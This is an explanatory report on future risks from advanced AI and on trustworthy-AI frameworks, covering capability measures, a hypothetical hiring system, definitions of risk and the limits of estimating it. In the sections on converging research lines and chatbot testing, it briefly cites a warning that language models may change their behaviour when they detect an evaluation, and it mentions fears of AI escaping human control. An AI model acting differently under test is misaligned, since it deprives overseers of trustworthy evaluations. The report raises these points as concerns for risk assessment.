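# Future Risks from Advanced AI and Frameworks for Trustworthy AI

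## What advanced AI is, and what ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists each contribute

Researchers who study the future risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) look at harms that could come from systems that nobody has built yet or that few people use so far. Researchers on trustworthy AI study what would make such systems deserve people's trust and how outsiders could check. The two subjects depend on each other, because checking that a system is safe enough requires some account of what might go wrong, and an estimate of what might go wrong is worth little without tests to support it.

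Ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists share this work, often on the same system and rarely with the same vocabulary.

### The systems and how developers build them

General-purpose AI is an AI model or system that can perform many different kinds of task. Large language models, for example, can answer questions, write software and summarise documents, whereas a program that only plays chess is narrow AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review for governments with over 100 contributing experts, also counts image generators and some predictors of protein structure as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt them to many uses. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so a model can leave the category when more capable ones appear. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with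 little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser. Most agents consist of a general-purpose model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model memory, tools and a way to act.

Developers train such a model on data instead of writing out the rules it follows. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual sequence. Developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (the "weights") to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers refine the model, either by training it further on specialised examples or by using reinforcement learning, which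 rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. Sometimes the reward comes from human ratings. In mathematics and programming, it can come from software that checks whether the answer is right, so feedback is cheap and nearly unlimited in those fields but much scarcer elsewhere.

Developers turn a finished model into a system by adding an interface, filters and connections to other software. They release it either as an open-weight model that anyone can download or as a closed-weight model available only through the developer's service, and they continue to monitor and update it. The same model can be released as more than one system. In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable has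 strong safeguards against misuse and is available to any paying subscriber, while Mythos is available to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for access. Any assessment of the model's safety therefore has to specify which of the two it covers.

Outside testers had examined the model before that release, among them the British government's AI Security Institute and METR, an American nonprofit. What they run are evaluations: structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. METR's widely shared "time horizon" is a good one to know in detail. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the original procedure, METR has people complete a large set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t:

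p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b ln t)))

The fit gives a and b, and b is negative because longer tasks are harder. The model's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half. That happens when a + b ln t = 0, so the horizon is exp(−a/b). A horizon of 40 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a human expert 40 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 40 hours, or that it can reliably do a week's work unsupervised.

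### How capable they are in December 2026

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold per year (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in late 2025, had put the doubling time at about seven months, or a little over threefold per year. They also listed multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not carry out independently, which was out of date within the year. In an experiment at Anthropic, Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and produced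 an operating system that boots on a laptop.

The same models do worse where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful; in another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. But the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for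 an employee. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick used a deliberately modest definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He concluded that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.

Small differences between leading models get more attention than they deserve. In November, OpenAI announced that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of multi-step professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, and that the two models ran at different settings.

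AI now also speeds up its own development. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Anthropic's models improved at certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and AI's growing role in the research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. These figures come from METR, which had unusually deep access to the company. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers, and METR warned that much of it allowed several plausible readings.

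### One hiring system, seen by three professions

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. It buys a system that uses a general-purpose model to rank applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 100. Of these, 75 are men and 25 are women.

Ethicists ask which harms matter and who may impose them. It isn't obvious that the applicant in place 101 has been harmed at all. *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*, by Belle, Chockler and colleagues, collects talks from a seminar at which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed that an action harms someone when it causes an outcome worse for that person than some default. The applicant may well have lost an interview if the default is a recruiter who reads all 1,000 applications with care, but perhaps not if it is a tired recruiter who stops after fifty. Choosing the default is a moral judgement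 that data about the system can't settle. Halpern also warned against just adding up expected harms across people, because a trivial loss to everyone can produce the same total as a grave loss to a few. Many people care about that difference, and they may also care that the company keeps the savings while the applicants, whom nobody consulted, suffer from the mistakes.

Lawyers ask who owes which duty to whom, and how to enforce it. Discrimination law names particular grounds (26 in France, including sex), and the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, classifies recruitment as a high-risk use. Enforcing these duties depends on someone noticing a breach, which is difficult for a rejected job applicant who sees only their own rejection and not the ranking. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from Britain's national programme on responsible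 AI, describes the same problem in credit scoring, where unfairness may come to light only after an identifiable group has lost out systematically for some time and many people may have been affected.

Philosophers at the same seminar also discussed whom to hold to account. Sander Beckers described moral responsibility as having two conditions: the agent's action caused the outcome, and the agent was in some way aware of its possible moral consequences. In the hiring case, a party may meet one condition but not the other. The employer rejected the applicants but may have had no idea how the model weighs a career gap. The model's developer may know that such models can absorb prejudice from their training data, but never saw the applications. People commonly call this a "responsibility gap". Shannon Vallor argued that responsibility is a set of social practices that people build whenever someone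 acquires a new power over others, as they did with steamboats and consumer finance, so nobody will find the responsible party by looking harder.

Computer scientists ask what they can specify, measure and guarantee. The gap between men and women is easy to measure here, since the system shortlisted 12.5% of the men and 6.25% of the women, so a woman's chance was half a man's. For several of the grounds in French law, such as political opinion or sexual orientation, applications rarely contain the data, so nobody can compute a gap even if there is one. Specifying what the system should have done is harder. One option is equal shortlisting rates for all applicants. Another is equal rates among qualified applicants, but this needs a record of who was qualified, which usually comes from the company's own past decisions. Guarantees are harder still. Michael Fisher, who works on the verification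 of autonomous systems, told the seminar that engineers can prove whether an agent will ever choose something bad, provided that it makes decisions using explicit logic. A ranking that comes out of billions of learned weights doesn't use explicit logic, so engineers can only test it on samples.

None of the three fields can do this work alone. A court cannot tell from the figure of one half whether the employer had a good reason for the gap. An engineer who is told only to "be fair" does not know which rate to equalise.

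### Two lines of work

From about 2016 onwards, people writing ethical principles for AI mostly had in mind systems like this one, which were already in use and applied to people with little say. Computer scientists who joined them concentrated on fairness because, according to Belle and colleagues, it seemed easier to define precisely than the other principles.

A separate group of researchers, many of them inside AI companies, worried that frontier models might soon be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. The document most typical of this group is the company safety framework, in which a developer states in advance which safeguards it will adopt once its models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic's current framework includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research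 right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as a sign that the company has already crossed it.

The main dates, for both lines:

- 2016 onwards: professional bodies, companies and governments begin to publish ethical principles for AI.
- April 2019: a European Commission expert group issues its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first safety framework.
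- November 2023: governments at the Bletchley Park summit in England call for an international scientific report on AI safety.
- May 2024: AI companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: the first International AI Safety Report appears.
- February 2026: the second edition appears, with a narrower scope.

These lines of work come together most firmly in the EU AI Act, which covers both hiring systems and the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers have also begun to take up concerns from each other's fields. RAi UK suggests widening the idea of trustworthy AI to include avoiding deception, and warns that language models may alter their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. That warning would have looked out of place in a paper on responsible AI five years earlier.

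Computer scientists also take up subjects from ethics and law, though less consistently. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left most of those subjects to others, including a new United Nations panel, but kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. The term "systemic risks" can also mislead, because in the report it means the effects of capable AI spreading through society and the economy, whereas in the EU AI Act it means large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

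### Two meetings

In March 2024 Belle and colleagues gathered 34 participants for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The organisers wanted a framework that would build "quantifiable responsibility and verifiable correctness" into every stage of software development. They invited people from machine learning, robotics, software verification and philosophy. Causality was the common theme, since blame, harm and explanation all depend on what caused what. Some participants had experience in law, but the organisers did not list it among the disciplines they had invited, which is odd because they hoped to turn regulations into something a machine could interpret.

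Participants in a breakout session agreed that over the next twenty years they hoped to see broader education for AI researchers, medicine-style professional licensing for safety-critical work, and standard ways to turn policy choices into design choices. They thought that an AI system arguably should not be used in a high-stakes setting if nobody is willing to take responsibility for it. They also wanted to protect developers who follow good professional practice from liability, or at least to cap it. The session only partly answered the questions that had prompted the seminar, leaving open how to define and quantify trust and what is lost when someone turns a deliberately vague legal rule into a number.

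A year later, on 8 April 2025, RAi UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association held a workshop in London for researchers, policymakers and industry leaders from Europe, Canada and Britain. The white paper that followed reports wide agreement on seven principles: transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness. However, there is no universally accepted definition of trustworthiness, and engineers have many metrics but no coherent way to link them to legal compliance. Someone still has to connect each principle to something measurable, case by case, and translating legal text into software requirements easily introduces ambiguity. The work is harder because, by RAi UK's estimate, the technology advances in cycles of six to twelve months, while new regulations and technical standards take three to five years.

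The workshop's hardest technical problem concerned general-purpose models. For older kinds of machine learning, engineers can define an "operational design domain", the conditions under which a system works safely and effectively, and test the system within it. The domain of a ranking tool trained for one employer, for example, covers certain jobs, languages and applicants. A large language model has no such domain because people can use it for almost any purpose, so if an employer buys a ranking tool that runs on one, nobody yet knows how to certify the underlying model.

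## What risk means and how it is calculated

Certifying the model behind an employer's ranking tool requires deciding what would make it too risky, but professions define risk differently. In finance it may mean uncertainty about the return on an investment, and some economists use it to mean variability, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Work on AI mostly uses the definition from safety engineering, the probability of a bad event together with its consequences.

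### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

The engineers' vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. Two international standards bodies wrote it for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. Exposure means that the hazard can reach somebody or something. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

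*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard even when nobody is on it. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. The paper expresses this as risk = hazard / safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk as small as desired but never zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't.

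One hazard of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines is that it can give a wrong dose. Under Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose that 20,000 people a year ask about a dose, that one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and that nine people in ten notice the mistake or check with a pharmacist. Then 20 people get a dangerous answer and two come to harm. An evaluation of how often the chatbot gets doses wrong provides only the one-in-1,000 figure. If the developer halves that rate and the better chatbot attracts four times as many questions, four people come to harm instead of two, even though each user is safer.

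### Four definitions side by side

Four definitions of risk recur in work on AI, those of Kaplan and Garrick, Guide 51, ISO 31000 (a general risk management standard, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*) and Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act (which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*).

| Source | What risk is | What can count as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Garrick, 1981 | A list of what can happen, how likely each item is and with what consequences | Any damage the analyst chooses to measure |
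| ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014 | "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | Damage to health, property or the environment |
| ISO 31000, 2018 | "Effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Any deviation from what was expected, including a welcome one |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The same as Guide 51, with "an" before "occurrence" | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |

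Kaplan and Garrick's version has the most structure. Each scenario s has a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The pairs of scenarios and damages (sᵢ, xᵢ), without the probabilities, are the hazard. An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a "risk curve", which shows how likely the damage is to reach or exceed each level. Kaplan and Garrick thought the popular phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". A one-in-ten chance of losing €100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 million both have an expected loss of €10, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike.

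Unlike the other definitions, ISO 31000's counts possible gains as risks. Kaplan and Garrick imagined an heir waiting to learn whether a rich relative has left $1 million or $2 million. They argued that the heir is uncertain but faces no risk, because there is nothing to lose. Under ISO 31000 the heir does face a risk. The standard also defines risk in terms of the objectives of whoever applies it, and ISO's *Risk management* describes it as guidance on risk faced by organisations. An employer could therefore follow it faithfully and consider rejected applicants only as people who might sue. ISO began balloting its members on a revised draft in January 2026.

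The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act used the word "risk" throughout without defining it, so *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) used Guide 51's definition. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, contained the definition that is now law. It also defined "significant risk" by severity, intensity, probability, duration and the people affected, but the final Act does not define that term. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of "safety component" but not the definition of "risk".

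Guide 51 was about injuries and damage, whereas the Act also covers privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. European standards bodies have tried to address this difference in a draft standard for AI providers, sent out for comment in May 2026 and reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The draft keeps Guide 51's definition of risk but redefines "harm" to include any interference with fundamental rights. It counts damage to property only when that damage can lead to one of the other harms.

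### Which event the probability refers to

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that three words in the Act's definition of risk are unclear: "probability", "severity" and "combination". They illustrate the problem with "probability" using a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, that rain will fall over about 40% of the area, or that it will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

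The same ambiguity is much larger for a system with millions of users. Take a hypothetical chatbot that causes serious harm in one conversation in 10 million and holds 10 million conversations a year. The probability per conversation is 0.00001%, which sounds negligible. Over a year the expected number of harms is 10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1. If every conversation carries the same small chance, independently of the others, the probability of at least one serious harm in the year is

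1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The chatbot is the same at 0.00001% and at 63%, and only the event has changed. Independence matters here as well. If harms came 100 at a time, say because a faulty update misled many users at once, the expected number would still be one a year. But such a batch would occur about once a century, and the chance of any harm in a given year would be about 1%.

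A company doesn't know the true rate, of course, and has to infer it from tests. Suppose that its testers run 10,000 conversations and find no harm. To see how bad the chatbot could still be, they can look for the rate p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

Statisticians call this the 95% upper confidence bound. At 10 million conversations a year, it comes to 3,000 serious harms. The chatbot could harm 3,000 people a year or nobody and still have a clean test. A chatbot that harms 100 people a year would pass the same test about 90% of the time. To lower the bound to one in 10 million, the testers would need about 30 million conversations without a single harm, or three years of use.

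Even the figure of 3,000 depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The test conversations have to be independent of one another and a random sample of those real users will have, including strange and hostile ones. The graders have to recognise every harm, although some happen at home days later. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6,000. The chatbot also has to behave in the test as it does in public, but RAi UK warned that language models may alter their behaviour during an evaluation. Testers who deliberately write difficult conversations also break the sampling assumption, which makes the test more cautious. Finding no harms is then more reassuring, but nobody can convert that result into harms per year without knowing how common such conversations are in ordinary use.

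Assessors who want a single estimate instead of a bound can get very different results from the same clean test. Using the observed frequency as the estimate puts the probability, and therefore the risk, at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior belief and updates it on the data, so the estimate stays above zero. With a prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the estimate is about one in 10,000, or 1,000 harms a year. Knowledge of similar chatbots might justify a much lower estimate. Gasiola and colleagues attribute the zero to "frequentists", which is slightly unfair because the bound of 3 in 10,000 is also a frequentist calculation.

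Kaplan and Garrick distinguished "frequency", the result of repeated trials, from "probability", a degree of confidence that depends on what a person knows. They gave the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. In their terms, the company whose test found no harm has observed a frequency of zero, but its probability of harm should be well above zero.

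### Severity when the harm is to a right

Engineers can grade injuries by severity. The EU's product-safety guidelines, as the British regulator OPSS summarises them, have four levels, from an injury that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. Other damage can be measured in money. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook, multiplies an annual probability by a loss in money, which gives the risk in euros per year.

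An interference with a right may cause no injury or financial loss. Under the European draft standard, looking at a person's data without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing comes of it and they never find out. The draft also doesn't require severity to be expressed as a number. Even the size of a tangible loss may depend on who values it, since property can be worth far more to its owner than to the market. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Yet EU judges sometimes have to give them a monetary value. In *Bindl v Commission*, which Gasiola and colleagues cite, they awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country.

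Some scholars of European data protection law object to measuring such harms. They see a fundamental right as a moral boundary around a person, and any unjustified breach of it as a serious wrong. They accept that reading one private letter differs from reading five years of diaries, and that a deliberate breach is more blameworthy than an accident, but they deny that this places violations on a scale from trivial to serious. The €400 award shows why this might matter. If the hypothetical employer unlawfully transferred the data of all 1,000 applicants, the harm, valued at €400 per person, would be €400,000, and a company that saved €500,000 by doing so could record a net benefit. These scholars would rule out clear violations, but they still see a use for risk assessment where it is unclear whether a practice would violate a right. The assessor can then ask how likely and how severe a violation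 would be, and require stronger safeguards accordingly.

Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts routinely rank interferences with rights. EU law allows governments and companies to limit many rights if the limit is proportionate, and courts can't judge proportionality without gauging how serious the interference is. The EU's Court of Justice did this in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the bulk retention of communications records. Each ruling that data protection outweighs the freedom to run a business, or the reverse, adds to a ranking that others can study.

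This reply is right about interferences, but it doesn't meet the objection about violations, because a court gauges an interference to decide whether it is a violation. The draft standard separates "qualified" rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions, from "absolute" rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency. For absolute rights there is nothing to weigh, so an assessor can only estimate the likelihood of an interference. Gasiola and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that harm to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose. A judge also ranks interferences after hearing both sides, whereas a company ranks them alone, beforehand and with money at stake.

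The courts supply a ranking without quantities. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes quantitative analysis, which produces numbers, from qualitative assessment, which produces adjectives such as "small". Gasiola and colleagues think that a coarse scale, from low to very high, can help assessors move from qualitative towards quantitative assessment. But the spacing of such a scale matters as much as the order. Suppose that one system has a 10% chance of causing "very high" harm and another has a 50% chance of causing "medium" harm. If the four levels score 1, 2, 3 and 4, multiplying probability by score gives 0.4 and 1, so the second system looks worse. If they score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the results are 100 and 5, and the first looks far worse. Both scales rank the levels in the same order, so the ranking alone cannot determine which system is riskier.

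### Three ways to combine them

The obvious way to combine probability and severity is expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harm, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity, and the sum covers all possible harms. A regulator could classify a system as high-risk if the total exceeds some threshold.

Gasiola and colleagues describe two other readings. In a balancing analysis, the assessor considers the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The assessor then chooses the lightest classification that leaves the balanced risk acceptable. In a severity-first analysis, the assessor sets a severity threshold and estimates probabilities only for systems that exceed it.

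Two hypothetical systems show how much these can differ. One controls chemical dosing at a waterworks and has a tiny chance of poisoning a town. The other is a shopping assistant that will very probably cost somebody a little money. The two systems are equally useful, and severity is in arbitrary units. The expected-risk threshold is 100. Regulation costs 50 units and removes 90% of the expected risk. A system with a severity above 10,000 counts as high-risk unless the probability of harm is under one in a million.

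| | Waterworks controller | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 10 |
| Severity | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Expected risk | 10 | 180 |
| Expected-risk reading | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Balancing | Saves 9, costs 50: leave alone | Saves 162, costs 50: regulate |
| Severity-first | High-risk | Not high-risk |

Most people would want the waterworks regulated first. Balancing does not rank it first here because it takes expected risk as its input. Balancing is more useful for comparing systems that do similar harm for different purposes. For example, the Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety reasons. The interference may be just as great in the excepted cases, and only their purpose explains why the Act treats them differently.

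Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act implies a balancing analysis that puts severity first. Their main evidence is that it bans some uses regardless of how likely the harm is, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because scanning a crowd interferes with the privacy of everyone in it, so the probability of harm is close to one and an expected-risk calculation could justify the same ban. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, is better evidence because a system enters that category based on its purpose, and only afterwards can its provider argue that it poses no significant risk in practice.

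### Risk hacking

It is up to the provider to make that argument, and the Commission has published no method for calculating the risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers choose whichever interpretation gets their system into a lower category. The chatbot's provider could quote the probability per conversation instead of per year. It could count only losses that have a price, or multiply probability by severity so that a tiny probability cancels out a catastrophe. Each choice is defensible on its own, which makes the practice hard to prove. The warning is based on incentives, and they do not cite a company that has done this.

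They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that a convenient figure appears beside the inconvenient ones. A test that finds no harm shows how much the choice of figure can affect a company's behaviour. A provider that stops after 100 harmless conversations has the same observed rate of harm, zero, as one that continues to 10,000, and it has spent less and had less chance of finding a harm. If it has to report the upper bound, stopping early makes its result look much worse. A bound based on 100 harmless conversations is about 3 in 100, or some 300,000 harms a year, compared with 3,000 a year after 10,000 harmless conversations. A regulator who asked for the bound would give companies a reason to keep testing, though they could still choose easy conversations.

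## Why the risks of future AI systems are hard to characterise

A regulator can ask a provider for an upper bound on its chatbot's harms because the chatbot exists and people broadly agree on what a dangerous answer about medicines looks like. A system due for release in two years does not yet exist, and there is no similar agreement on what dangerous behaviour from it would look like. How much this matters depends on what kind of ignorance the analyst faces.

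### Four states of knowledge

Roulette players don't know where the ball will land, but they know the odds. On a fair wheel with 37 pockets, each number comes up about once in 37 spins, and studying the wheel further won't improve that estimate.

If a provider's chatbot gets through 10,000 test conversations without causing harm, the test gives the provider only an upper bound on the rate of harm. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, in the easiest form to reduce, because more test conversations would narrow the range.

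In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One example is whether some government will let an AI system launch nuclear weapons within ten years. The answer is yes or no, but there is no set of similar cases to count and no theory from which to compute the odds.

In 2020 the economists John Kay and Mervyn King used the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot list all the possible outcomes. Someone who was asked in 1890 what might go wrong with motor cars could have named collisions and frightened horses, but would not have named children poisoned by lead in exhaust fumes, because oil companies only began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s.

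Some statisticians deny that Knightian uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, exists. They argue that a person can always say at what odds they would bet. They can also handle radical uncertainty, in which some outcomes are unknown, by adding "anything else" to the list and giving it a probability of, say, 5%, so that the probabilities sum to one. But a risk estimate also requires a severity, and an analyst has no grounds for saying how bad "anything else" would be without saying what it is, and other analysts cannot check the 5%.

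### The case against estimating

The case against trusting any estimate of a future system's risk starts from what an analyst would need in order to make one:

1. a list of what can go wrong;
2. past frequencies, or a sound model to use in their place;
3. a tested system that resembles the one people later use;
4. tests that show what the system can do and what it will do;
5. a world that does not change in response.

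Advanced AI deprives the analyst of all five, the argument goes, so any figure is a guess.

The argument is too simple if it treats the five conditions alike. An incomplete list makes the total too low, whereas an unrepresentative test can make it too high or too low. An analyst also needs less to judge whether a new model is riskier than last year's than to estimate deaths per year. It therefore matters how hard AI makes each condition to meet.

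### Listing what can go wrong

In most fields, the list of possible harms is nearly complete before the analysis starts. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of liver damage from new medicines. Doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it does to a patient, so they only have to find out how often a given dose causes it. For frontier AI, analysts have broad categories, such as disrupted transport, failed power grids, new pathogens and loss of control over weapons, but they would still have to specify who does what in each case and how much damage follows.

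Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into observed, imagined and unimagined. An event becomes imagined when someone writes it down in enough detail to assess it, and observed when it happens. People who consider only observed events tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. The essayist Nassim Taleb named this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

To show where the missing list does its damage, Carpenter and colleagues borrow a formula from insurance:

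X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, i = 1, 2, …, N(t)

The total loss X(t) is the sum of the losses Zᵢ from the N(t) catastrophes that occur up to time t. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ per year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss per year is λξ. A €10 billion event that happens once in 50 years on average therefore adds €200 million a year to the expected loss. An actuary can estimate λ and ξ for hailstorms. For an AI catastrophe, the actuary would first need a distribution for Zᵢ, which requires knowing what kind of event it would be.

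One proposal for estimating the risks of future AI systems is to pair scenario writers with insurance underwriters. The idea comes from American terrorism insurance, where the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One request described a car bomb containing radioactive material and specified the street corner in Atlanta, the date, the time and the wind. For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed scenario, and underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would add the result to a published running total, then repeat the process with a new scenario.

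The mathematics shows what an analyst loses by not taking part. Such an analyst might still think of a given catastrophe, with probability π, and would then underestimate the yearly loss by

Σ (1 − πₖ) λₖ ξₖ

summed over all the imagined catastrophes k. In the €200 million example, an analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of the event counts €50 million on average and misses €150 million. The gap is widest early on, before casual observers catch up.

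But this error is measured against the underwriters' own estimate, not the true loss. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If the underwriters' €200 million were instead four times too high, the analyst who never took part would arrive at the correct €50 million by luck. There are no real catastrophes to check the estimates against. The American exercise doesn't settle the matter, because insurers in it mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Insurers also know what buildings and medical care cost, whereas a scenario about AI may involve damage that nobody has ever priced.

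Carpenter and colleagues also expect the pairing to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters can assign a low probability to a lurid story they did not write. They assume that underwriters estimate frequency more accurately for larger imagined disasters. The reverse seems more likely, since people have least experience of the largest disasters. Even so, the proposal has a modest advantage over an analyst's private hunch, because it produces a written scenario and a probability that other people can dispute. It can reduce the number of events nobody has imagined, but not to zero.

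### Frequencies, or a model to replace them

Some harms from AI, such as wrong answers or rejected job applications, are already common enough to count. Rare and very large harms are harder to assess because none have been counted, and a few years of records provide little evidence about events that might happen once in fifty years. Counts also go out of date. When the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, incidents from a year ago involve systems that could finish tasks only about a tenth as long.

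Engineers can often estimate a risk without data on how often similar failures have happened. They can calculate the load at which an unbuilt bridge would collapse, because they know the physical laws that govern steel. Nobody knows comparable laws for predicting what an AI model will do from its billions of weights. Analysts can instead trace the steps from a hazard to a harm or ask experts, but they still need a basis for the probability they assign to each step.

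The standard insurance formula makes the problem look easier than it is because it assumes that one catastrophe does not make another more likely. Carpenter and colleagues concede that real events would probably come in bursts, for instance after attackers discover a new weakness, and that a failed power grid would take financial markets down with it. They say that analysts can modify the formula to allow for this. Doing so, however, requires estimating how strongly events trigger one another, again without data.

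### The system tested and the system used

Providers of AI systems keep changing them, so tests of one version may not show how the next will behave. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases where an updated system gives a different output for the same input and even expert users can't tell why. A doctor who has used a diagnostic tool for a year knows which of its warnings to take seriously. After an update, that knowledge may be wrong without any sign of it on the screen. Two hospitals using the same product can also get different results because their data or update schedules differ.

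The EU AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to have a high-risk system reassessed after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller changes do not require reassessment but still alter how far people should rely on the output. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them with notices, and stopping updates would make the system perform worse as conditions change. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds so that users hear only about changes large enough to matter for their work.

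Giving a model tools changes its risks more than most updates do. Suppose the provider of the medicines chatbot lets it order repeat prescriptions. The model gets doses wrong no more often than before. But nine in ten people caught a wrong dose when it appeared on a screen, and perhaps only half do now that it goes straight into an order. Of the 20 people a year who get a dangerous answer, ten then come to harm instead of two, although every evaluation of the model gives the same result.

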